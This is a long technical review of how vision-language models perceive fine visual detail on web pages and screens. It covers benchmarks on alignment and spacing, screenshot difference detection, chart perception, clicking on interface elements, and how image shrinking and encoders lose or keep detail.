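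The rankings fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 was 21 points ahead of Qwen3.5-397B on FullFront's real pages, but Qwen was ahead on at least seven of PerceptionBench's ten skills, including counting and comparison. If both tests measured one general ability to see detail, the order should have been similar. Claude may have been trained more on screens. Different image settings, different reasoning effort or any leakage of FullFront's questions could also have changed the order.

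Running recent models on the older tests would help separate these explanations. Percept-V and Do You See Me already have human scores, and neither team could have tuned its questions to GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Percept-V's results stop at GPT-5-mini, and Do You See Me's stop at models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If GPT-5.5 scored in the eighties on both, most of its deficit on PerceptionBench would come from the choice of questions. Scores near 60% would mean that much of its progress on web pages hasn't carried over to other images.

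## Which visual properties do models misjudge?

Many of models' mistakes about web pages concern geometry, such as whether two things line up or which of two gaps is wider. Models do better when the answer depends on the text. In a 2026 test in which models compared two versions of a page, the best model found 70% of the changes to text. No model found more than 27% of the changes to the direction of a colour gradient, although these changes alter more pixels. For any one property, models make fewer errors as the difference grows.

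### Questions that every 2025 model failed

Sun and colleagues recorded the kind of mistake involved in each of the 200 FullFront questions that every 2025 model with full results got wrong. Alignment accounted for 21.5%, size for 19.5%, positioning for 18.5%, spacing for 15.5%, and other kinds of mistake for the remaining 25%.

These are shares of the failures, not error rates, so they depend on how many questions covered each property. If a fifth of FullFront's 1,800 questions concern alignment, alignment is about as hard for models as everything else. The categories also overlap because most answer options combine several claims.

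Choosing option A in the question about "Enroll for free" and "View details" could count as an error of alignment, positioning or font weight. Option A describes a vertical offset that doesn't exist, and the models that chose it rejected a true statement that two things are equal.

When asked about four unevenly spaced social media icons, two InternVL models answered that the spacing was even, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a learned expectation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the uneven spacing but also wrongly reported that the LinkedIn icon was out of line. Design checks with these models could therefore have missed flaws or raised false alarms.

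Wrong answer keys are also a problem for this set. A model that sees the page correctly will fail a question whose key is wrong, so faulty questions are concentrated among those that every model fails. In the worst case, where all the experts' misses were errors in the key, roughly 60 of the 1,800 questions would be faulty, and those could make up almost a third of the 200.

Errors in the answer key are most likely for properties that depend on a few pixels, because the OmniParser coordinates behind the questions aren't exact. In the sample output that Sun and colleagues print, two pieces of text that seem to share a line start 56.1% and 55.8% of the way down the page. On a page 2,000 pixels tall, those coordinates are six pixels apart, though the text may well be level. The reviewers would have had to catch such cases by eye.

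Other teams have found similar errors in their own tests. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find design faults on phone screens. One team member checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabeled, even though a program had planted the faults and recorded each one. Leaving out those 85 changed the models' overall scores by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bad labels would matter much more in a set that contains only shared failures.

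Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, report that GPT-5 consistently failed only one of the questions they used from a graph-literacy test. The answer key listed 25 and GPT-5 answered 24, but 24 is closer than 25 to the value found by drawing a straight line from the top of the bar to the axis.

The 200 questions also reflect the errors of older models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made far fewer errors, but Sun and colleagues do not break these down by property.

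### Changing one property at a time

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by creating the differences themselves. They started with pages modelled on real sites, changed one property of one element in the page's code, and took a screenshot before and after. They kept a pair only if pixels had changed inside the element's bounding box and nowhere else. The record of each edit is the answer key.

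The test has 3,900 such pairs, 100 for each combination of 13 properties and three sizes of change. A small change to letter spacing widens or narrows the gap between letters by 6% of the font size, about one pixel in 16-pixel type, and a large change is about three pixels. A small change to text alters one character, and a large one alters at least five. Another 500 pairs show the same screenshot twice.

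Models received both screenshots at their original size, 1280 × 800 pixels. They were told that a change "may have been made" and asked for every visible difference. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each answer with the record and accepted any description of the right effect, so "thicker text" counted for a change in font weight. Three volunteers checked 477 of its judgments against the images, and at least two of them agreed with 97% of those judgments.

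The table shows the share of changes that some of the 13 models found. The last column shows the share of identical pairs on which each model reported a difference.

| Model | Large changes | Medium changes | Small changes | All changes | Invented differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
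| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |

Even the best model missed three in five changes overall, but detection varied widely with the kind of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87% of the changes to how items are spread across a row, which shift the whole row. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes to text, which a model can detect by reading both versions. Kimi K2.5 found 58.3% of the changes to an element's opacity.

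At the other end, the best score on gradients was 26.7%. The median model found 13.3% of the changes to corner rounding and 4% of the changes to line height, the vertical space between lines of a paragraph. The kind of website made little difference, with scores averaged over all models ranging from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolios.

Models were relatively good at noticing that an element had moved in DiffSpot, although alignment and positioning errors were prominent among their failures in FullFront. The two tasks require different comparisons. In DiffSpot, a model can compare an element with an identical copy in the other screenshot, whereas to tell whether two buttons are level, it has to compare different elements, with different labels and backgrounds, in a single image.

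The rate of invented differences shows how cautious each model is. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each reported a change on just two of the 500 identical pairs, while GLM-4.6V-Flash did so on 121. Two open models never invented a difference, but they reported almost nothing and found only 4% to 5% of the real ones. The prompt told models not to guess, so a cautious model may have left out changes it noticed but was unsure of. DiffSpot's scores are therefore a lower bound on what models can perceive.

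### How would people do?

Nobody has measured how many of DiffSpot's changes people would find, so the 40.7% measures how much the best model missed but doesn't show how it compares with people. The volunteers only checked verdicts. Many people would probably miss some of the small changes, such as an extra pixel between letters. Zhang and colleagues point out that which differences people notice between two pictures depends on their attention and on what the change means, as well as on how many pixels differ.

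*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) has the nearest human comparison, based on pairs of photographs, X-rays, aerial images and drawn shapes. People answered a random tenth of the questions and scored 95.5%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On questions about attributes, such as colour and size, people scored 92%, their lowest score in the ten categories. GPT-5 scored 83.6%, GPT-4o scored 51.5%, and guessing would give 35.9%.

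An 8-point deficit on attributes is small compared with DiffSpot's results. The main reason may be that the multiple-choice questions specify which property to compare, while in DiffSpot a model has to search a whole page for an unknown kind of change. If so, models miss some of DiffSpot's changes because they don't look in the right place. GPT-5 trailed by much more, 35 points, on questions about how an object had moved between two video frames.

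*ScreenProof* tested newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models saw one phone screenshot at a time, with nothing to compare it to, and had to draw a box around anything wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues again found large differences between properties. The models found nearly every word that broke in the middle, but few labels whose letters touched and only 5% to 19% of the icons that didn't match the others on the page. A fault counted as found only if the model's box overlapped the correct one closely enough, so the models may have noticed some of the faults they missed but drawn the box in the wrong place.

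False alarms were far more common without a second screenshot. The models flagged between 18% and 62% of real screens that had no planted fault. The hand check found genuine flaws in some of those screens, but too few to explain these rates.

### Angle, area and volume

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the visual cues in charts by how accurately people judge them. Position along a common axis came first, followed by length and angle, with area and volume further down. In *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision. They also trained versions of Llama for each task. The human scores for angle, area and volume came from 25 online participants in an earlier study.

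The error measure is the average of

log₂(|answer − true value| + 0.125),

so one extra point means an error about twice as large. The trained models scored 5.01 on angle, against 3.22 for people. On area they scored 10.09 against 3.64, and on volume 8.63 against 5.18. Taken literally, the models' errors were about 3.5 times as large as people's on angle, 11 times on volume and nearly 90 times on area. Nguyen and colleagues also report that models beat people at reading bar charts and pie charts.

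Neither result is reliable, because the models' and people's scores almost certainly use different units. In one experiment, the task is to estimate how many dots, up to ten, were added to a cloud. If errors were counted in dots, the human score of 5.46 would mean a typical error of 44 dots, so the score makes sense only if the human errors are percentages. The models' average error on area was 1,816, which can't be a percentage.

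The same mismatch makes models look better than they are on bar charts. The prompts asked models to compare two bars and answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest possible error, 1, would score log₂(1.125), or 0.17, which is better than people's scores of 1.25 to 2.72. In percentage points, the models' typical error was about 15 to 23 and people's was about 2 to 6, so people were probably much more accurate.

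Comparisons between tasks that share a scale are more reliable. The trained models' average error was 0.06 on bar charts and 0.18 on pie charts, and people also did worse on pie charts. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), a paper on designing charts for machines to read, summarises later tests with similar results. Models did best with positions along an axis, less well with length, and worst with area and lightness. The paper takes this as a sign that machines have their own ranking, and warns that it varies by task, but the order is broadly similar to Cleveland and McGill's for people.

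Nguyen and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Yang and Chen found that GPT-5 was about 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on 107 chart questions that GPT-4V had failed.

### Do errors shrink as differences grow?

Models' errors in judging size decrease gradually as the difference in size grows. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models rank similar shapes from smallest to largest and measured the share of pairs each model ordered correctly. Guessing would get half right. When the shapes' scale factors differed by 0.05 to 0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 ordered 82.2% of the pairs correctly. That rose to 95.6% for differences of 0.10 to 0.20 and 99.8% for larger ones. The weakest model, InternVL3.5, scored 67.5%, 84.2% and 97.5% across the same three ranges.

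This is how a slightly inaccurate measuring instrument would behave. If the result carries over to web pages, a model would seldom be wrong about a button 25% wider than its neighbour, but would often be wrong about one 7% wider. Page designers care about differences much smaller than 7%.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on differences of varying size and found a similar slope for brightness. The model was near chance at a 5% change and needed a change of about 25% to pass 70% accuracy. For changes in size, the object's original size mattered more than the percentage change. DiffSpot's scores also fall steadily as changes get smaller, although three steps are too few to show the shape of the curve.

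When different properties are compared, changes that alter more pixels are not reliably easier for models to find. Across the 13 kinds of change Zhang and colleagues tested, the correlation between the number of pixels altered and how often models found the change was −0.08. With only 13 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Even so, models found changes to gradients and line height much less often than changes to text or position, although the gradient and line-height changes altered more pixels.

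Angles also break the pattern because models often measure the wrong side of an angle, reading 351 degrees as about 10, and making the angles more different from one another wouldn't prevent this. Chen and colleagues estimated from the rankings that, with angles below 90 or above 270 degrees, this happened 3.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, 18.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 23.9% for InternVL3.5. Shading the inside of each angle roughly halved the rate for all three models, which suggests that they could measure the angle but had picked the wrong side.

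## How well do models read text and locate elements?

A model has to find two buttons before it can judge whether they are level, and until recently models were much better at reading a page than at finding things on it. In 2024, GPT-4o read most text on web pages correctly but could rarely click on a named control in professional software. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was clicking the right control 92.7% of the time. Even so, a high click score is weak evidence that a model can judge alignment.

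### Four skills on the same pages

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WebUIBench*, tested 29 models on 719 real web pages, most of which they cut into slices about as tall as a browser window. They had the code of every page, so a program could write the questions and the answers. Four kinds of question concern perception:

- Classifying: which types of element (text field, button or image) appear in the slice?
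- Naming attributes: what colour is this element or its text, in RGB values? Are its corners rounded or square?
- Reading: what does the text inside the red box say?
- Locating: which cells of a 4 × 4 grid does this element occupy, or what is its exact bounding box?

The table gives the scores of four leading models and the average of the seven closed ones.

| Model | Classifying | Attributes | Reading | Locating |
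|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 79.8% | 79.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.9% | 70.3% | 76.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.1% | 78.9% | 83.4% | 24.5% |
| Average of seven closed models | 64.6% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 32.5% |

Locating elements was the weakest skill of every closed model. Their strongest is harder to identify because the scores use different scales. Attribute questions have the highest average score, but some have only two options, and a nearly correct colour earns partial credit. Telling rounded corners from square ones is also much easier than noticing a change in how rounded they are, which models seldom did in DiffSpot.

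The reading score is the similarity between the model's answer and the correct text, counted in shared characters. A model that reads "Emails" as "Email" gets 10/11, or 91%. GPT-4o's 79.1% could therefore mean that it copied most texts perfectly and a few very badly, or that it made small mistakes in nearly all of them. (The paper also prints an average over the four skills, which is too low for most models because it divides the sum by five. GPT-4o's should be 71.7% rather than 57.3%.)

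Models did worse on exact boxes than on grid cells. In one example, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-78B named some of the right cells but drew boxes nowhere near the element. Lin, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of pixel-level understanding. This is plausible, since a cell of an average slice measures about 450 × 309 pixels, so a model can pick the right one with only a rough idea of where the element is. But the same pattern could appear if a model saw a shrunken copy of the image and gave coordinates in that copy's scale, which would make its boxes wrong without affecting its grid cells. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) had to correct about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers on another test because of this scale error.

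These models all date from 2024. DiffSpot provides more recent, though indirect, evidence on reading. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 found text changes at more than twice its overall rate for finding changes, so reading still seems to be one of the models' better skills.

### Clicking on one named element

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of how well models locate elements on a screen. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, covering three operating systems and 23 professional applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screenshots during their normal work, drew a box around each target and wrote the instructions. Models are scored on how accurately they click the target.

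The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot's area on average, compared with 2% in an earlier test called ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen (3840 × 2160 pixels), a square target covering 0.07% of the area is about 76 pixels wide. An older Claude model would receive it shrunk to about 29 × 29 pixels, roughly the area of one visual token.

The best model at the start of 2025 was OS-Atlas-7B, an open model trained to find interface elements. It found 18.9% of the test's 1,581 targets, while GPT-4o found about 13 (0.8%). OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the targets that had a text label but only 4% of the icons without one, so locating elements depended heavily on reading.

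OS-Atlas-7B did much better when it had less of the screen to search. Li and colleagues raised its score to 40.2% by cropping the screenshot around its first guess and asking again. The score reached 48.1% when GPT-4o suggested which parts of the screen to search. GPT-4o could evidently work out roughly where a control should be, even though it couldn't click on it.

Other zooming methods followed. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that zooms in step by step and scored 52.8%. Jahin and Parvez report a score of 61.6% for RegionFocus, which repeatedly enlarges part of the screen for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The largest general models then overtook these specialised systems. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* page, which collects published scores, lists GPT-5.2 at 86.3%, and OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for that model.

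| System | Date | Zoom or search | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | No | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Early 2025 | No | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B, guided by GPT-4o | Early 2025 | Yes | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GUI-Spotlight | 2025 | Yes | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| RegionFocus | 2025 | Yes | 61.6% | Jahin and Parvez |
| GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | Not stated | 86.3% | LLM Stats |
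| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | No | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | No | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No | 92.7% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.2 but scores almost ten points lower, most likely because GPT-5.2 had a tool for cropping the image and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. Scores achieved without such a tool are safer to compare, and they still rose from 18.9% to 92.7% in under two years. The latest gain was also large, with GPT-6 Astra missing about 115 targets compared with about 365 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

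The official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* was last updated on 30 September 2025, so it can't be used to check the 2026 figures. Li and colleagues give no human score, so it isn't clear how many of the 115 targets a practised user would hit.

### From clicks to whole tasks

Small differences in accuracy add up because a computer-using agent clicks many times in one task. If a task needed ten correct clicks and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake, a model that hits 76.9% of its targets would finish the task 7% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that hits 92.7%. The true effect is smaller because real agents can often see that a click went wrong and try again, and most everyday targets are larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro.

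Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, measured the effect by swapping parts of an agent. Their agents had up to 50 steps to complete each of 719 tasks within a single application, on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or the web. GPT-4o completed 9.35% of the tasks by itself. When it kept the planning but left the locating to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for interfaces, it completed 26.60%, or 2.8 times as many. UI-TARS-1.5-7B doing both jobs completed 23.02%, so replacing its planning with GPT-4o's improved the result by a factor of only 1.15. (Some of the success rates in the paper's discussion are lower, because they are really scores for efficiency from the same table.)

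Wang and colleagues conclude that locating elements was the main bottleneck. This was clearly true of GPT-4o, which hit only 2.9% of the targets in their own locating test. But their other results suggest that better locating helps less once a model can click reasonably well. UI-TARS-72B-DPO hit 74% of the targets, compared with 64% for its smaller relative UI-TARS-1.5-7B, yet it completed only 25.33% of the tasks, about two points more than the smaller model. All the agents failed most tasks, and the best completed only 8.78% of those that involved several applications.

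The whole-task configurations for MMBench-GUI weren't yet public in January 2026, so other teams couldn't easily repeat that part of the benchmark. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) therefore reports results only for understanding and locating.

Newer figures also suggest that locating elements matters less than it did. GPT-6 Astra missed about a third as many targets on ScreenSpot-Pro as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 72.6% to Sol's 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks with partial credit. Most of the points still lost on those tasks probably have little to do with finding buttons.

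### Instructions that don't name the target

Locating an element gets harder when the instruction doesn't describe what it looks like. Wang and colleagues tested each element with two instructions, one describing its appearance and position and the other its function, such as "Search some latest posts" for a magnifying glass. On Windows screens, UI-TARS-72B-DPO found 78.6% of the elements from the first kind of instruction and 51.8% from the second. Part of that drop comes from limited knowledge of software rather than poor vision.

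To test spatial relations on their own, Jahin and Parvez wrote 497 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a reference point but have different targets. For example, one might ask for the icon to the left of the debugger button and the other for the icon to its right. A model that always clicks on the most prominent icon can get only one right. The pairs cover seven relations, including above and below, inside and outside, and first and second in a list.

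Five people checked a sample of the questions, and 185 remained after those that most of them found ambiguous were dropped. The majority picked the right target on 96.9% of the remaining questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 32.4% on the same questions, and GPT-5 scored 29.7%.

But the people had a much easier job, because they only had to say which of two marked boxes the instruction meant. The models had to choose where to click on the whole screen. The human figure also comes from a vote, so individuals probably did slightly worse.

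Claude Opus 4.7 clicked inside one of the two boxes on only 62 of the 185 questions, and chose the right one on 60 of those. GPT-5 chose the right box on 54 of the 57 questions where it clicked inside one. Jahin and Parvez infer that the strongest models understand the relations about as well as people do and fail mainly because their clicks miss both elements. However, the 62 questions could have been the easy ones.

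In a second experiment, the researchers drew a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and let the model answer with a number. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, which supports their explanation. Claude Opus 4.7's rose only from 31% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had understood 97% of the relations would have done far better, so either the easy-question explanation is partly right or something went wrong with the answer format. The published results don't show which.

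Some relations were also harder than others. Of all the clicks by the 19 models that landed on a candidate, about 90% were on the correct one for left/right, above/below and nearest/farthest. For inside/outside and visible/hidden, about 55% were, hardly better than chance. These last two relations appeared only on screens drawn by a program.

Models were also biased towards the left of the screen. They clicked on one of the two candidates 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. Jahin and Parvez suggest that models have learned to expect the main controls there, which would be a layout prior, a learned expectation of how pages usually look.

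The scores may understate what Claude Opus 4.7 can do. To keep coordinates consistent, Jahin and Parvez shrank every image to at most 1,500 pixels on its longer side, though this model accepts up to 2,576. The median target in their real screenshots took up 0.05% of the image, or a square about 25 pixels wide at the reduced size. On those screenshots, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 hit either candidate only 12% of the time.

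### Listing everything on the screen

An agent, or a tool that checks designs, may need the position of every element on a page, not just one. *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this called ScreenParse, with 771,000 web page screenshots and 21 million labelled elements. A program extracted the box around each element from the page's code, and a model then refined the labels and filtered out bad pages.

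Their main measure is the area shared by the model's boxes and the correct boxes, divided by the total area covered by either, so a perfect answer scores 1. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.294 and the smaller InternVL3-2B scored 0.111. The researchers then trained their own model on the dataset. It has 316 million parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as Qwen3-VL-8B, and scored 0.606. Training on the same data also raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 0.228 to 0.585, so much of the weakness came from a lack of training on the task rather than from the size of the models.

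The measure is lenient because a single large box around a menu covers the pixels of every item in it without separating them. When the type of element also had to match, the best model in the comparison scored only 0.197.

OmniParser V2 scored 0.270. The score is probably low partly because ScreenParse counts containers such as navigation bars and cards as elements, and OmniParser may leave many of them out. Still, an OmniParser tool supplied the coordinates behind FullFront's questions, so the score is another reason to think that the human review of those questions was important.

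Gurbuz and colleagues also ran their model on ScreenSpot, the earlier and easier test of locating elements. The model usually found the right area but drew the edges inaccurately. Its boxes covered 84% of the target pixels on desktop screens, but it drew a reasonably tight box around only 22% of the targets.

### Hitting a target and measuring it

Judging alignment depends on locating edges, and neither clicks nor the usual scores for boxes test this strictly. Suppose a model estimates the vertical centre of a 40-pixel-tall button with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 pixels. About 95% of its estimates will fall inside the button, which would be a very good click score.

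Suppose the model has to say which of two such buttons is higher, and the true difference is 4 pixels. Both position estimates contain an error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 pixels. The model will pick the right button only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To be right 95% of the time, it would need errors with a standard deviation of about 1.7 pixels. A model with errors twice that large would also hit 40-pixel buttons practically every time, so a click test on buttons of that size can't distinguish the two models.

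Tests that score bounding boxes are only a little better. A common rule accepts a box if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that is off only vertically can be off by a third of its height, or 13 pixels for a 40-pixel button, and still pass.

The calculation for the two buttons assumes that the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a model can be much better at comparing positions than at clicking. For example, a model that reports all its positions in the pixels of a shrunken image could miss every target but still give two level buttons the same vertical coordinate. A model might also compare the buttons directly, without estimating the position of either.

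Results from 2025 show that the two skills can be only loosely connected. In MMBench-GUI, GPT-4o hit 2.9% of the click targets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit 4.7% and InternVL3's large version hit 72.2%. On FullFront's multiple-choice questions about the details of synthetic pages, the same three models scored between 46% and 54%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have given some click positions in the wrong scale, which would make their click scores too low without affecting their multiple-choice answers.

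## Is the detail lost on the way in, or present and unused?

A model that describes two buttons as level when one is four pixels higher may never have received the offset, or may have received it and not used it. Both failures happen. Experiments on 2026 models show that small text disappears when a service shrinks a large image. The evidence that models fail to use detail they have comes mostly from drawn shapes and objects in photographs, and almost all of it concerns small open models.

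### What each explanation predicts

Detail can go missing before the model receives the image, if the service shrinks it, or in the encoder, which may describe the pixels too coarsely. If the detail survives both steps, the language model may still fail to use it. The wrong answer looks the same in every case. Researchers therefore change what the model receives, or read out what its encoder produced, and compare the results with predictions like these:

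| Where the detail goes missing | Send more of the original pixels | Enlarge the pixels already sent | Train a classifier on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service shrinks the image | Helps | Doesn't help | Fails |
| The encoder describes the region too coarsely | Helps | Helps | Fails or does poorly |
| The language model doesn't use what the encoder recorded | May help | May help | Succeeds |

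The "may help" entries make zoom experiments hard to interpret. An enlarged region takes up more visual tokens, which could make a detail harder to overlook even if the encoder had recorded it before the zoom.

### What shrinking does to a four-pixel offset

GPT-4o shrinks the shorter side of a large image to 768 pixels, so a page 1,440 pixels wide and 2,000 tall becomes 768 × 1,067, and a 4-pixel misalignment shrinks to about 2 pixels. If an encoder with 14-pixel patches processed the smaller image, each patch would cover about 26 × 26 pixels of the original page. After the usual 2 × 2 merging, one visual token would cover about 52 × 52 original pixels, which is taller than most buttons, and the misalignment would be about a thirteenth of the token's height.

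The offset is small but still there. A one-pixel misalignment would be harder to detect because it would shrink to half a pixel, which can show up only as a slightly different shade along the button's edge. Differences in font weight are just as thin and just as easily lost.

Newer models often avoid this loss. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 14-pixel patches and 28-pixel tokens, but it accepts up to 4,096 tokens per image. The example page needs about 3,700 tokens, so it would fit at full size. Shrinking now mainly affects captures of very long pages and very large screens.

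Users may not notice when an image is shrunk before it reaches the model. This shrinking caused the scale errors that Jahin and Parvez had to correct in GPT-5's clicks. From its answers on a 3840 × 2160 screenshot, they concluded that the model had worked from a copy with a 1,024-pixel side. Their printed example fits a copy about 1,300 pixels wide better, because scaling the click up from that width puts it on the target. At that size, the target would have been 11 pixels tall instead of 32.

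Dividing an image into patches can also lose detail, but it doesn't have to. A 14-pixel patch contains 588 colour values, and Muse Glimmer's encoder describes each patch with 1,536 numbers, so there is room to record where in the patch an edge lies. Whether an encoder does so depends on its training. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test of clicking in medical software, argues that a model can't pinpoint a target smaller than one token, only the area around it, which is too strong as a general rule.

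### Experiments that change the resolution

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well seven current models read text of different sizes. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey canvas, inside a red ring that made it easy to find. The capitals were between 4 and 128 pixels tall, and the canvases ranged from 1,024 × 768 to 8,000 × 6,000 pixels. The table gives the letter height, in original pixels, at which each model read half the codes perfectly.

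| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older size limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The two rows for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are the clearest test of shrinking because they differ only in image size. On the two largest canvases, the newer limit preserves 1.74 times as many pixels per side. If shrinking alone determined what the model can read, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratio on the largest canvas was 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, close to the prediction. On the next largest, it was about 1.55 for both, so the prediction was too high.

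Qwen's results show that shrinking the image isn't the only problem. The service that hosts Qwen leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the letters still had to grow from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels for Qwen to read them. On the largest canvas, Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters only 0.06 of a token tall, which counts against the idea that a token can't hold details much smaller than itself.

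These figures suggest that models can read ordinary web text at ordinary sizes. Capitals in 16-pixel type are about 11 pixels tall. On the whole-page capture of 1,280 × 5,000 pixels described earlier, they would shrink to just under 6 pixels for a newer Claude model and 3.5 for an older one, so probably only the newer model could read them. Text on a crowded page is likely to be harder to read than a single code on a blank canvas.

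When letters were less than half the height a model needed, no model read a single code, and nearly all of them gave answers saying they couldn't read it. FullFront's questions offer no "can't tell" option, so a model that has lost the detail has to guess.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into up to nine tiles and sending them along with an overview raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Claude receives about half of the photographs at full size even without tiles, and on those the tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photographs that Claude shrinks, the tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. If the two groups of photographs were equally hard, restoring lost pixels explains most of Sonnet's gain on the shrunken photographs but only about a quarter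 of Haiku's.

Small screen elements show a similar pattern. *AdaGround* (2026) reports that accuracy in locating them rose steeply with target size up to about three visual tokens, and much more slowly beyond that. Zooming in added 8 to 11 points for targets smaller than one token, but made no significant difference for targets of two or more tokens.

Shrinking the images can't explain everything models miss on pages. Claude Opus 4.7 received DiffSpot's screenshots at full size and still missed 59% of the large changes. Either its encoder represented the changes too coarsely or its language model didn't use the details the encoder captured.

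Scores on some tests barely change with image resolution, which can mean that the tests don't require fine detail. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 8.68% on images of 64 × 64 pixels, while GPT-4.1 stayed almost stable as the resolution fell. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks step by step and found that many answers stayed the same under the strongest blur and still earned credit, so those answers can't have depended on fine detail. On a page, a model could similarly rely on expectations about how pages are usually laid out. The effect of resolution also depends on the task. *Simple o3* (2025) found that a higher limit on image size helped with perception and documents but gave no significant gain on reasoning benchmarks.

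### The same pixels in more tokens

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, come closest to separating the explanations. They collected 2,753 cases in which an open model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after a zoom into the right region. The three models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, have 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each case, the researchers looked for the cheapest substitute that also fixed the answer:

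- repeating the visual tokens the encoder had already produced for the region
- removing the background, or encoding the region again at the same size
- enlarging the region from the shrunken copy the model had already received
- cutting the region from the original image, which adds new pixels

They also applied each treatment to a random region of the same size and credited a treatment only if it worked on the right region and failed on the random one.

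The models first received an image with one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, or about a quarter of its width and height. Enlarging the relevant region of that image, without adding new pixels from the original, fixed 47% to 73% of the cases, compared with 1% to 3% for enlarging a random region. In those cases, the models had received enough information but couldn't use it at that size. They needed new pixels from the original in 23% of the cases in a test about objects in photographs, 41% in a test of small details, and 50% in a test of reading text. When the first image had a quarter of the original's pixels, these shares fell to 12%, 23% and 23%.

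Shrinking a page from 1,440 to 768 pixels wide cuts its pixel count by a factor of 3.5, close to the reduction in the milder condition. If page details behaved like these photographs, the missing pixels would explain between an eighth and a quarter of the errors that zooming can fix. The rest would come from how the model processes the image it receives.

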